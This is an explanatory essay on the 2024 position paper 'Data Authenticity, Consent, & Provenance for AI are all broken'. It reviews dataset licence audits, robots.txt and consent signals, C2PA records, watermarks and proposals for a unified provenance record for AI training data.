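# The 2024 Position Paper "Data Authenticity, Consent, and Provenance for AI Are All Broken"

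## What the paper argues and the evidence behind it

*Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and six colleagues, is a position paper, which means it argues for a view instead of reporting an experiment. It argues that no complete system exists for establishing where the text, images and audio used to train AI models came from, whether they are genuine, and whether the people who made them agreed to their use. Several tools each do part of that job, and the authors want them to work together.

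A version with seven authors came out in March 2024 in the collection *An MIT Exploration of Generative AI*. The authors posted the longer paper on the preprint server arXiv in April and revised it in August. In June, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy issued a short policy brief, *How to Fix Data Authenticity, Data Consent & Data Provenance for AI*. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, included the paper as a spotlight poster in its 2024 programme. The abstract of the MIT version, which The Living Library reprints, states that "dubious collection practices have spurred crises". The later conference abstract uses softer wording, stating that existing practices "have led to challenges".

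Seven of the eight authors worked at MIT. Longpre, a doctoral student who studies how to train and evaluate language models, leads the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI datasets. Mahari was studying for a law degree at Harvard and a doctorate at MIT. Naana Obeng-Marnu is a writer, digital artist and designer. William Brannon, a doctoral student, and Jad Kabbara, a postdoctoral researcher, belonged to MIT's Center for Constructive Communication. Tobin South was a doctoral student in the Human Dynamics group led by Alex "Sandy" Pentland, the senior author. Katy Gero, of Harvard, is an author of the conference paper but not of the MIT version or the brief.

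### The terms and the thesis

Suppose a woman photographs a flooded street and puts the picture on her website, with a caption and a note that newspapers may reprint it if they name her. A crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, adds the picture and caption to the training data, a collection of billions of others that a company uses to train an image generator. Their provenance is the record of who took the picture and when, who cropped it, which collections passed it on, and what terms she set. The picture is authentic if it really is her photograph of that street and nobody has altered it. Even if it is authentic, she hasn't consented to this use, because she gave permission only to newspapers and nobody asked her about AI. Consent doesn't establish authenticity either, since people can consent to the use of pictures they faked.

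Longpre and colleagues use "provenance" in a narrow and a wide sense. In the policy brief, they define it as a piece of data's origin, source and history of ownership. In their earlier audit of datasets, described below, they also include licences and general characteristics such as language and topic. The position paper needs the wide sense because its authors want a single record to help with privacy, bias and copyright as well as origin.

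Longpre and colleagues argue that "no complete system for data provenance exists." They find a patchwork of ways to attach information about origin to a file, ways for owners to opt in or out, forms for documenting datasets, and libraries that gather the documentation. Each covers a different fact, and a developer deciding whether to use the flood picture needs all of these facts together. A digital signature could show that the woman took the picture, but not whether she agreed to its use in training. An entry in an opt-out register could settle that, but it doesn't help later users if someone repackages the dataset and copies the picture without the entry. Longpre and colleagues call unification "a precondition" for solving the ethical and legal problems of AI data.

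They also write that they are not proposing a new standard, only showing how existing ones could be unified. Indeed, the paper lists properties that a joint framework should have but does not specify a format. However, the authors call for a consortium to promote "a specific standard", so the remedy still depends on someone writing or choosing one.

Longpre and colleagues limit their argument to large generative models, a narrower scope than the title suggests. These models produce text, images or other content and are typically general-purpose. Their developers tend to scrape huge and varied parts of the web and document little of what they take. The argument doesn't cover, for example, a hospital training a small model on its own scans.

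### The incidents, and what became of LAION-5B

The paper motivates its argument with past failures. The most serious involves LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to web images, most of them with captions, compiled by the nonprofit LAION. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared the dataset with databases of digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. He found many hundreds of matches, as well as new suspected images that outside parties then verified. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023.

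LAION re-released LAION-5B on 30 August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. It had checked the links against some 16 million fingerprints, most of them from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and removed 2,236 (LAION, 2024). These include the 1,008 links that the Stanford investigation had counted as live. LAION treats 2,236 as an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead, and rejects extrapolations to "many thousands". The position paper's figure of "thousands" of such images reported is therefore somewhat high.

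The LAION-5B case supports openness and early screening more directly than it supports the paper's thesis that provenance tools should be joined up. Every entry in the dataset had its web address attached, so its provenance was on record in the narrow sense, and Thiel could examine the dataset only because LAION had published it. LAION's filters missed the links in question, and a comparison with lists held by specialist organisations caught them. Longpre and colleagues do not work through any case where two tools together would have prevented a harm that neither could prevent alone.

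The other incidents are copyright suits against Stability AI, Midjourney and OpenAI, and demonstrations that models can leak personal information from their training data. Later work has made the leakage look worse. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers extracted two entire copyrighted books, *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They usually started from a passage at the beginning of a book, and in most trials the output diverged from the book partway through the first chapter.

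Without training records, outsiders can test a model to learn what it trained on, but only up to a point. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), capable models reproduced passages they had never trained on at essentially the same rate as matched training passages, because they were copying text already in the prompt. By that paper's standard, reproduction is evidence of memorisation only when the model gives the passage a higher probability than comparable unseen text would explain. A developer's record of the training data would be a far simpler way to find out what the model trained on.

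### Why the checking has to come before training

LAION could clean its list, but that didn't change models already trained on the old one. Training slightly adjusts a very large set of shared numbers for each example, and none of them corresponds to the flood picture alone. The sure way to remove the picture is to retrain the model without it. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), a single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

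Machine unlearning tries to alter a finished model so that an unwanted example no longer influences it, without the expense of retraining. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues judged that such methods often fail to remove the information fully or damage the model in other ways. Later work supports this. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that current methods are immature and trade completeness against practicality and robustness. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that supposedly deleted private information can be recovered from the scores a model assigns to possible next words, with no extra training and no access to its internal workings. Other researchers have recovered erased material by storing the model's numbers at lower precision or by training the model briefly on related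 text.

For systems that combine a model with outside memory or search, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) find in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that testing the model alone cannot show that the data is gone from those outside stores, or that its influence will not return after later updates.

All this makes a strong case for checking early, but not for unification, since a developer could screen every item just as early with five unconnected tools. The case for unification has to rest mainly on the needs of the people who would use the record.

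### Who would gain

Longpre and colleagues first discuss how provenance records would help creators. Artists ask for "the three C's" (compensation, control and credit), but none of these is practical if they can't find out whether a company used their work. A provenance record would let them give or refuse consent, check that they received credit, and seek payment where they have a claim. It would also help novelists and illustrators who want to use AI, because they could see whether a model had trained on their language, genre or style and choose a tool accordingly.

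Developers would gain partly in quality, because a model's behaviour tends to reflect the composition of its data. Good records would help them avoid private or commercially restricted material and avoid unknowingly including machine-written text in a training set. They might also discover useful datasets that people now overlook because the documentation is lacking. Researchers, whom the paper mostly treats alongside developers, could more easily reproduce one another's results.

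The public's concerns are bias, privacy and accountability. People can pressure a company over its choice of data only if they know what it chose. A community might also want to stay out of a dataset, such as one used for facial-recognition surveillance.

These interests can conflict. A record that lets an illustrator claim payment also exposes the developer to that claim, and the authors say that "perverse incentives" keep companies from disclosing their data because disclosure may invite lawsuits.

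### Where the numbers come from

In the abstract, Longpre and colleagues base their conclusions on "a large-scale analysis" of training data and existing solutions, but the paper contains two tables and no new measurements. The first table compares seven tools or kinds of tool on coverage and on whether users can verify, search, extend and attribute with them. The second lists the kinds of information a good record should hold. Longpre and colleagues rated the tools by their own judgement, and one of the seven entries is their own project, the Data Provenance Initiative, which they rated as having all four abilities and "limited" coverage.

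The measurements come from the group's earlier audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which examined 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study on 30 August 2024. Developers use these datasets for finetuning, the later stage of training in which smaller, curated sets of examples make a model better at particular tasks or more helpful and less harmful.

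One of the paper's examples, the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, shows how a licence can get lost. Its makers took paragraphs from over 500 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write more than 100,000 questions about them, so the dataset has at least two layers of authorship before anyone repackages it. Someone then bundles it with hundreds of other datasets, and someone else uploads the bundle to a sharing site under whatever licence seems right.

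To trace the licences back, the annotators worked through five steps.

1. They gathered every licence reported for a dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face, Papers with Code and arXiv, and in the collection itself.
2. They looked for a licence that the dataset's own authors had given to the data, as distinct from the accompanying code.
3. They recorded its type, such as a standard licence, a custom one or a request form, or "unspecified" if they found none.
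4. They sorted it by what it permits: whether commercial use is allowed, whether users must credit the source, and whether they must share adaptations on the same terms. Where a dataset had several licences, the strictest condition counted.
5. They noted other facts that a company's lawyers might weigh, such as the original source of the text, who made the dataset and how many others already used it.

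The annotators then compared their results with what three popular sites displayed.

| Site | No licence given | Same use category as the audit | More permissive than the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

Mahari and colleagues cut the share of datasets with no known licence to about 30% by consulting the original authors' statements. They suspect that many of the wrong labels arose because contributors mistook a licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

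Zewe, in *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*, reported that more than 70% of the datasets omitted some licence information and about 50% had information with errors. These two faults overlap heavily in the 2023 figures, because a missing label counts as a mismatch whenever the annotators found a licence, and also as "more permissive" when that licence was restrictive.

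The audit classed 432 datasets as limited to non-commercial or academic use. On Hugging Face, 217 of these had no licence label, 93 had a restrictive one, and 122 had a label that allowed commercial use. Those 122, under 7% of all the datasets audited, would mislead even a developer who treats a missing label as a warning. The equivalent number is 58 on GitHub and 7 on Papers with Code. The audit is therefore very good evidence that licence information goes missing, and more modest evidence that sites give the wrong permission.

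Some of the 432 also depend on Mahari and colleagues' debatable choice to count OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Those terms forbid customers to use OpenAI's outputs to build competing models. The researchers acknowledge that the terms are a contract and may not bind third parties who never agreed to them. More generally, they relied on what dataset makers said about their own licences, assumed that those makers held rights in their datasets, and warned that none of this was legal advice.

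The sample is also concentrated in five of the 44 collections, which supply 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets. They include Google's Flan Collection, with 450, and the multilingual xP3x, with 467. The way datasets are labelled in one large collection can shift every percentage, and the auditors chose not to remove datasets that appear in more than one collection.

Even so, the central finding matters for policy. Stella Biderman, executive director of the research group EleutherAI, who was not involved in the audit, told Zewe that many policy proposals assume people can correctly identify the licences attached to data, and that the audit shows they cannot. The audit also shows that experts can recover much of the missing information, but that doing so takes a lot of work. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers just to find out where the texts had originally come from.

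The largest gap is between the audit's subject and the position paper's. Longpre and colleagues write about models whose developers scrape the web, and most of that material goes into pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. The audit covers curated finetuning text, which people assembled for machine learning and usually meant to license. Scraped web pages seldom come with a dataset licence that an annotator could trace, and the audit doesn't measure how many such pages their owners would have wanted left out.

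## Checking where an item came from and whether its owner agreed

The narrowest check covers one file or web page. A developer whose crawler finds the flood photograph needs to know whether it is genuine and whether its maker would let a company train on it. There are separate tools for each question, and in the position paper Longpre and colleagues find gaps in both sets.

### Signed records and watermarks

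The best-known authenticity tool is a signed record developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a partnership of Adobe, Microsoft and dozens of other companies.

1. A camera or editing program writes statements about the file, such as the time, the device and any edits.
2. It computes a hash of the image data and of each statement. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data.
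3. It signs the hashes with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised issuer ties the matching public key to a manufacturer or publisher.
4. It stores the statements, signature and certificate inside the file, or on a server to which the file links.
5. A viewer's software recomputes the hashes, tests the signature with the public key and looks for the issuer on a list of trusted ones.

If someone paints a car out of the flood picture, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. An honest editor adds a second signed record that refers to the first, so the records form a history of the picture.

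Longpre and colleagues overstate how difficult this information is to remove. A screenshot doesn't include the record, and many websites strip it when they resize an uploaded picture. The signature reveals alterations, but a picture that has lost its record can't be distinguished from one that never had one. A valid signature can also mislead. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras, in multiple-exposure mode, would sign a picture it hadn't taken.

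Watermarks are part of the content. For example, a program can use a secret key to generate a faint pattern and add it across all the pixels of an image. A detector with the same key measures how strongly an image correlates with the pattern. The correlation is close to zero for images without the watermark.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so the mark has to lie in the choice of words. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses the preceding word and a secret key to sort the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list before the model picks each word. It then slightly raises the scores of the green words. Where several words would do, the model picks green more often than chance. The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green words, *G*, in a passage of *T* words. If a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary is green each time, the test score is

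z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked 200-word passage should contain about 100 green words. A count of 130 gives z ≈ 4.2, which chance alone would produce about once in 90,000 passages. If another program rewords the passage and only 12 of the 30 extra green words survive, z falls to 1.7, which about one unmarked passage in 22 would reach. This is why the position paper singles out text as the medium where watermarks are easiest to remove.

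Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market. Marks that survive would help developers keep machine-made material out of their training data, but they would not help the photographer, whose picture was not generated by AI.

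Longpre and colleagues also object that authenticity tools certify source and integrity but can't easily carry facts about copyright, privacy or bias, and that they suit single files better than compilations. The first objection needs qualifying, because a companion specification to C2PA defines a signed statement about AI training, with the values "allowed", "not allowed" and "constrained". A photographer could therefore attach a refusal to the file itself, although it would disappear along with the rest of the record. The second objection stands, because a developer with a billion images would have to check each file, and the results wouldn't show how someone had selected or filtered the collection.

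### Asking through the website, or through a register

Most tools for consent build on robots.txt, a plain text file in a website's top directory. Each group of lines names a crawler and lists the paths it should avoid, and an asterisk instead of a name applies to all crawlers. Website owners devised the file in the 1990s to manage search engines, which have generally respected it, but the file can't block a crawler that never reads it.

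Several proposals extend the idea to AI, including separate files called ai.txt and learners.txt, and a "noai" tag that the art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced for its artists' pages. AI companies instead published names for sites to list in robots.txt. OpenAI's GPTBot is a crawler, while Google-Extended has no crawler of its own, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Google-Extended*. Sites use the name to tell Google whether it may train its Gemini models on pages it already collects and look up those pages to support, or "ground", Gemini's answers. This choice does not affect the AI summaries in Google Search.

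A consent register records creators' choices directly, rather than through the websites that host their work. Spawning, which calls its product a "consent layer" for AI data, collects creators' opt-ins and opt-outs in a searchable database. The dataset-sharing site Hugging Face has integrated this information.

Longpre and colleagues object that robots.txt can only express yes or no. A photographer can't use it to allow non-commercial, openly released models and refuse the rest. It also records the wishes of whoever runs the server, who may not be the creator. A register lets creators record their own wishes, but entering the works is slow when each needs its own entry. Every AI company also needs custom code to make its crawlers follow these signals, and many may not bother.

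### Two audits of what owners have said

Three months after the position paper, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how websites were using these signals. They studied C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large text collections drawn from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each collection (about 3,950 after merging the lists) and 10,000 random domains found in all three. They then recovered monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from the Internet Archive, covering January 2016 to April 2024.

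Restrictions rose sharply after OpenAI and Google introduced their opt-out names in 2023. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three collections came from sites that fully blocked at least one of the AI organisations in the study. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among large news sites from 3% to nearly 45%.

The abstract overstates the finding when it calls such text "fully restricted from use", because a site counted as restricted if it blocked any one of the organisations. Among C4's largest sites, those that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text, those that blocked Google's AI training 9.8%, and those that blocked Meta 4.1%. Some owners may have singled out OpenAI on purpose, but many probably didn't know the names of the other companies' crawlers. The owners of 4.5% of sites had blocked "anthropic-ai"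 or "claude-web", names that Anthropic says are not its own, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

Terms of service were more restrictive than robots.txt. About 45% of C4's text came from sites whose terms limited crawling or use, though the margins of error are wide (for RefinedWeb, the estimate was 53% plus or minus 30 points). The two signals often contradicted each other. For example, a site might allow non-commercial use in its terms but block academic crawlers in robots.txt, which can't express the exception. This is good evidence for the objection that a yes-or-no signal is too crude.

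In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) carried out a similar audit of images in CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions that the DataComp project compiled from Common Crawl. They used the pairs with English captions from two of its published subsets, which contain 12.8 million and 128 million pairs. They looked for owners' wishes in several places.

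- **Copyright notices.** They searched the captions, the text visible in the images and the copyright field that cameras and editing programs can write into a file. In the larger subset they found 1.22 million images with a notice, and scaling up gives about 122 million for the whole of CommonPool.
- **Terms of service.** The 50 domains that host the most images account for about 45% of the English pairs. Some 60% of those images came from domains whose terms forbid scraping.
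- **Watermarks.** The researchers looked through 955 random images themselves and found visible marks on 106, which implies a rate of 9–13% across the collection.

The three searches for copyright notices hardly overlapped. In the smaller subset, they produced 123,843 hits on 123,096 different images, so at most 747 images turned up in more than one search. A developer who checked only captions would have found fewer than one in ten of the 123,096 images.

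Automatic detection of the watermarks worked badly. One detector's score, which reflects both missed marks and false alarms, was 97 out of 100 on a standard test but 47 on images from CommonPool. The detector tended to mistake any writing in a picture for a watermark. The LAION-5B dataset came with a watermark score for every image. Lee and colleagues found that, at the usual threshold, this score caught about half of the marked images, and two-thirds of the images it flagged had no mark.

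These figures don't all measure refusal. A copyright notice asserts ownership without mentioning AI, and a work has copyright with or without a notice. The 60% figure may not reflect what page owners wanted. CommonPool records the address of the image file but not of the page that displayed it, and many sites keep their images with a storage company such as Amazon, which has its own terms. Nearly 46% of the images from the top 50 domains came from companies that store or host content for others. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask dataset makers to publish page addresses too.

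### Whether crawlers obey

A refusal in robots.txt works only if the crawler reads it. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked 130 self-identified bots in their university's web logs for 40 days while varying the rules in robots.txt. The bots complied less often as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely fetched the file. Traffic at one university can't establish a compliance rate for the whole web, but bots that identify themselves presumably comply more often than those that don't.

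Developers can also bypass robots.txt unintentionally. Common Crawl obeys the file, but a developer who uses CommonPool downloads the images separately, with software that gives no crawler name by default, so a rule against GPTBot doesn't apply to it. In the smaller subset, Lee and colleagues counted about 578,000 images on sites that mention GPTBot in robots.txt, and 93% of these were on sites that block it completely. They also found sites that now block Common Crawl, probably because the owners changed their minds after the archive copied their pages. The published list still links to these sites.

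### One photograph, five checks

Suppose the photographer lets a local newspaper show her flood picture online. The newspaper keeps its images on a storage company's server. Her camera doesn't produce C2PA records, but she has filled in the copyright field.

| Check | Result | Who is responsible for it |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA record | None | Nobody |
| Copyright field in the file | Her name and the year | The photographer |
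| robots.txt on the image server | Crawling allowed | The storage company |
| Terms of the newspaper's site | Scraping forbidden | The newspaper |
| Consent register | No entry | Nobody |

A crawler operator who starts from a newspaper's page can find its ban on scraping. But a developer working from a list like CommonPool has only the address of the picture file, so they don't see the newspaper's terms, and the server lets them download the picture.

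Even a developer who had all five results wouldn't know whether the picture may go into a training set. The photographer has claimed ownership, the storage company has allowed machines to fetch files, and the newspaper has set rules for its visitors, but none of them has addressed training. No standard ranks the three statements either. Putting the strictest first would let the newspaper refuse on behalf of a photographer who might have agreed, while putting robots.txt first would let the storage company give permission for a picture it doesn't own.

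Publishing software can widen the gap. According to TheDropTimes' *Drupal AI Training Controls and Content Rights Gaps* (2026), Drupal, a widely used system for running websites, can store a picture's licence, but publishing a preference about AI training is a separate task.

### Newer signals

The most important attempt to fix this is under way at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its AI Preferences group, now almost two years old, wants sites to state how their content may be used, rather than having to list who may fetch it. *Consent in Crisis* had recommended the same change.

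Progress has been slow. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target for proposed standards. That month's draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), noted that its contents did not yet reflect consensus. Another version followed on 14 September, according to the IETF mailing list. By November, the group had nearly agreed on the definitions of "AI training" and "search", according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), but was still arguing about uses such as a chatbot fetching a page to answer a question.

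The August draft allows three values for each use: allowed, disallowed and unknown. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies unless the parties have another way to settle it. The photograph lacked a rule of this kind, but this one wouldn't help because neither a copyright field nor a site's terms count as a statement in the draft's vocabulary. Training on the photograph would therefore be "unknown", and the draft doesn't specify how to treat that value. Keller and Thomson also write that recipients remain free to ignore a preference, and that finding one in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server.

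On 30 October 2026 four companies moved ahead of the group. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would honour a shared entry in robots.txt, which Anthropic's Kevin Kelley had proposed. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the proposal's example, in which a site refuses AI training for everything except its press kit:

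```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use where robots.txt normally names a crawler. Only a week earlier, Google had released a video explaining that robots.txt controls crawling, not how content is used, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Illyes*.

This largely solves the problem of names, at least for the four companies. It doesn't allow conditions, and whoever runs the server still decides for the creator. Its meaning will also vary somewhat between companies. According to a statement quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026), Google plans to treat the entry as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site has set that separately. A site that refuses training this way will therefore also drop out of Gemini's grounded answers.

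The proposal is one person's submission and has no formal standing at the IETF, though Cooper thinks the companies' support could make it the standard in practice. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google aims for early 2027. Cooper writes that all four companies have committed to 2027, but OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* gives only "the coming months" as a date. Anthropic has begun building support, but Rijo found no date from the company.

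Really Simple Licensing, which Reddit, Yahoo and other web publishers backed at its launch in September 2025, lets a site state the missing conditions precisely. The site links from its robots.txt to a licence file, where it can ask for credit, a fee for each crawl or a fee each time an AI system uses the content in an answer. Version 1.0 came out in December 2025. A site still can't make a developer read or accept its terms.

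### The case for open access

Some people oppose stricter consent rules. Noble (2026) defends automated access to public information as a central benefit of an open internet in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. People rely on automated access to find, preserve and analyse what is online, and AI training is only one of its uses.

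*Consent in Crisis* supports part of this argument. It found that as the list of AI crawlers grew, many site owners blocked every crawler. Others blocked Common Crawl or the Internet Archive so that AI companies couldn't get their pages there. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, so scholars in many fields lose material because of a dispute between publishers and AI companies.

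Lee and colleagues want consent to be opt-in instead, since many owners have never heard of scraping or registers and can't refuse what they don't know about. That is a fair criticism of any system that takes silence for agreement. But opt-in would be very hard to apply to a collection like CommonPool, where nobody has recorded who owns the pictures. In practice it would favour companies that can afford to license large archives. In the position paper, Longpre and colleagues similarly warn that documentation standards could burden small developers and researchers so heavily that the largest companies benefit.

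The harm to archives and scholars comes mostly from tools that block other uses along with AI training, so a way to refuse only training would reduce it. A newspaper that can refuse training at four large companies with one entry has less reason to block the Internet Archive. It will still have some reason as long as developers can take its pages from an archive's copy without checking what the newspaper asked for.

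## Documenting whole datasets in one shared record

Many developers who train on a newspaper's pages or pictures download them in a dataset that other people have already merged, filtered and republished, rather than from the newspaper's site. The owner's terms can get lost at each of those steps.

Suppose the flood photograph enters a university's collection of disaster pictures, along with the photographer's name, the date and her terms. A second team merges this collection with 200 others to train a captioning model. Its software keeps only the images and captions, which are all that training requires. The team uploads the result to a sharing site that has one licence field for the whole upload, and picks a permissive licence. A third team filters the pictures and republishes them under a new name. The teams have unintentionally dropped the photographer's terms, and a developer who downloads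 the third version can recover them only by searching old web pages and papers. Longpre and colleagues find this problem is worst in these "datasets-of-datasets", which have no standard structure for passing the information on.

### Forms and libraries

Researchers have designed several forms for documenting a dataset. Datasheets contain many questions for the dataset's makers about why they built it, how they collected it and what it contains. Data statements, intended for language data, mainly record whose speech or writing a dataset holds and who labelled it. Data cards are shorter summaries. The Data Nutrition Label is modelled on food labels and draws on a form with 55 questions, most of which take free-text answers. The Data & Trust Alliance, a nonprofit consortium, worked with 19 corporations, including IBM, Nike and Walmart, on a more compact standard that also traces a dataset's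 lineage.

These forms can record far more information than a signature or a robots.txt file. But dataset makers fill them in unevenly, and usually nobody checks the answers. Free text also makes automatic filtering harder. For example, a filter that searches for a licence code will miss "please write to us before any commercial use".

A form is useful only if developers can find it, so the position paper also reviews three libraries of datasets. Common Crawl accurately records the address, time of copying and raw content of each web page, but little else. It supplied 60% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, and it estimates that it now supplies 70–90% of the training text for nearly all large language models. Hugging Face has a vast range of datasets, but users write the documentation, which Longpre and colleagues call uneven and often incorrect. Their own project, the Data Provenance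 Initiative, has detailed and accurate records but covers relatively few datasets.

No library combines wide coverage with depth and accuracy, mainly because doing so takes too much labour. Software can log a web address and a time for billions of pages, but a person has to read a dataset's original paper to find out who wrote its questions and on what terms.

Longpre and colleagues rate these forms and libraries alongside the tools for authenticity and consent. A dash below means their table gives no clear yes or no.

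| Tool | Media | Coverage | Verify | Search | Extend | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content authenticity | Limited | Growing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| robots.txt | Web pages | Growing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Consent registers | All | Growing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation standards | All | Growing, uneven | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common Crawl | Web pages | Wide | Yes | Yes | No | No |
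| Hugging Face | Limited | Growing, uneven | No | – | Yes | – |
| Data Provenance Initiative | Limited | Limited | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The paper gives its authors' own project full marks, and some of its other ratings are puzzling. It gives Common Crawl a "no" for attribution even though Common Crawl keeps the web address of every page, and it gives robots.txt a "yes" even though robots.txt doesn't name any author.

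### The proposed framework

Longpre and colleagues want the unified framework to have five properties.

1. It should cover any medium and any source. A collection of narrated videos would need one record, instead of separate ones for the pictures, the speech and the subtitles.
2. It should be verifiable, so that users can check an entry or at least judge how reliable it is. The authors expect errors, and suggest an editing system like Wikipedia's and confirmations from the people who made the data.
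3. It should be structured, so that software can search, filter and combine records. "Non-commercial" has to be a fixed value in a fixed field.
4. It should be extensible, with room for new kinds of information and for the disclosure rules of different countries.
5. It should be "symbolically attributable", which means that each dataset names its sources in a form that software can follow, even after someone repackages it. A program could then trace a dataset's ancestors and work out which terms apply.

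Letting communities extend a shared record format makes it harder to keep the format consistent. If three communities each add their own field for consent, a search of one field misses the records that use the other two, so somebody has to decide which additions become standard.

The paper also lists what a record should hold:

- evidence of authenticity, such as signatures and watermarks
- the uses and audiences to which the creators consented
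- the types of data and their file formats
- links to the sources from which someone assembled or derived the data
- how the data came about, and which people, organisations or models produced it
- when people created, collected, released or edited it
- whether it contains private information
- intellectual property claims, terms of use and relevant regulations
- characteristics such as size, sensitive content and measures of quality
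- a log of who edited the record.

A unified record would store the result of a C2PA check and an entry from a consent register as fields alongside the data's licence and lineage, and the record would stay attached to the data.

Longpre and colleagues doubt that any single group could build such a system. They propose a consortium of creators, developers, researchers and policymakers, modelled on the World Wide Web Consortium, which was central to developing the web's standards. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because developers have less immediate reason to keep the record than browser makers have to follow web standards. Users notice when a browser departs from those standards because pages break, but a model trains just as well on data with no recorded lineage, so a developer who skips the record loses nothing at first.

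### A merged dataset, worked through

Suppose a company finds a dataset of 55,000 captioned photographs merged from three sources. The first source supplied 40,000 under a licence that allows any use, the second supplied 10,000 for non-commercial use only, and the third supplied 5,000 with no recorded licence. If each photograph keeps a link to its source, a program can select the 40,000 that allow any use and exclude the rest. If whoever merged the sources drops the links and applies the first source's licence to the whole dataset, all 55,000 look cleared for commercial use.

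A more careful compiler who has lost the links is safest applying the strictest terms to everything, but the company then loses 40,000 pictures it could have used. Real text collections have the same problem. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that 96% of the text was limited to non-commercial or academic use when licences were judged by collection, but only 21% when they were judged by the separate datasets inside each collection.

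Even a complete record of a dataset's lineage can't settle a conflict between two sets of terms. Some licences require any adaptation to carry the same licence, so there may be no lawful way to license a work that combines material under two different ones. Another common conflict arises on YouTube, where a person can upload a video under a permissive licence but the site's terms forbid outsiders to crawl it. A good record would show both the licence and the site's terms, but a court would have to decide which one binds the developer.

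A merging rule also cannot detect a false entry at the source. If whoever published the 40,000 pictures had copied them from a news agency, every record would still trace back to a permissive licence, and the program would clear all of the pictures.

### What tracing by hand can cover

In that 2024 audit, 43 authors traced 3,916 public datasets (3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video) to their original sources, sometimes through a chain of code repositories, websites and academic papers. They recorded each dataset's own licence and the terms of the websites or AI models its contents came from.

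| Share of material | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's licence is non-commercial | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| At least one source restricts commercial use | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

The gap between the two rows is strong evidence that restrictions get lost on the way from source to dataset. But the second row probably overstates how much material is restricted, because one restricted source was enough to count a whole dataset as restricted. Longpre, Singh and colleagues also report that encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, contributed over 1 trillion of the 2.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in the text datasets. Wikipedia's licence allows commercial use. A developer needs a link for each item to separate usable text from restricted text, as in the example of the 55,000 photographs, but this audit only documents datasets as a whole.

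Hand tracing produced information that no automatic tool had. It showed, for instance, that YouTube supplies 71% of the video and 69% of the speech, and that organisations in Africa and South America made less than 0.2% of the material in each medium. The second finding supports the position paper's claim that good records would help people study bias as well as copyright.

But the audit leaves out images and companies' private datasets, and its text is for finetuning and similar late stages of training. Pretraining data is far too large to audit this way, since Common Crawl alone adds several billion pages a month. Common Crawl now publishes a list of material that owners have asked it to exclude, because many people who use its archive don't know about the legal notices it has received. Publishing the list takes little effort and helps with the worst gap, although developers who already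 hold older copies have to remember to check it.

### What people have built since

The Data & Trust Alliance released version 1.0 of its standard in 2024, and in 2025 the standards body OASIS set up a committee to develop it further. The standard is structured, suits many kinds of data, and records lineage. However, each company fills in the record for its own data, and the format can't show whether the answers are true. The involvement of 19 corporations by 2024 is a sign of demand, but not a measure of how many datasets carry such a record.

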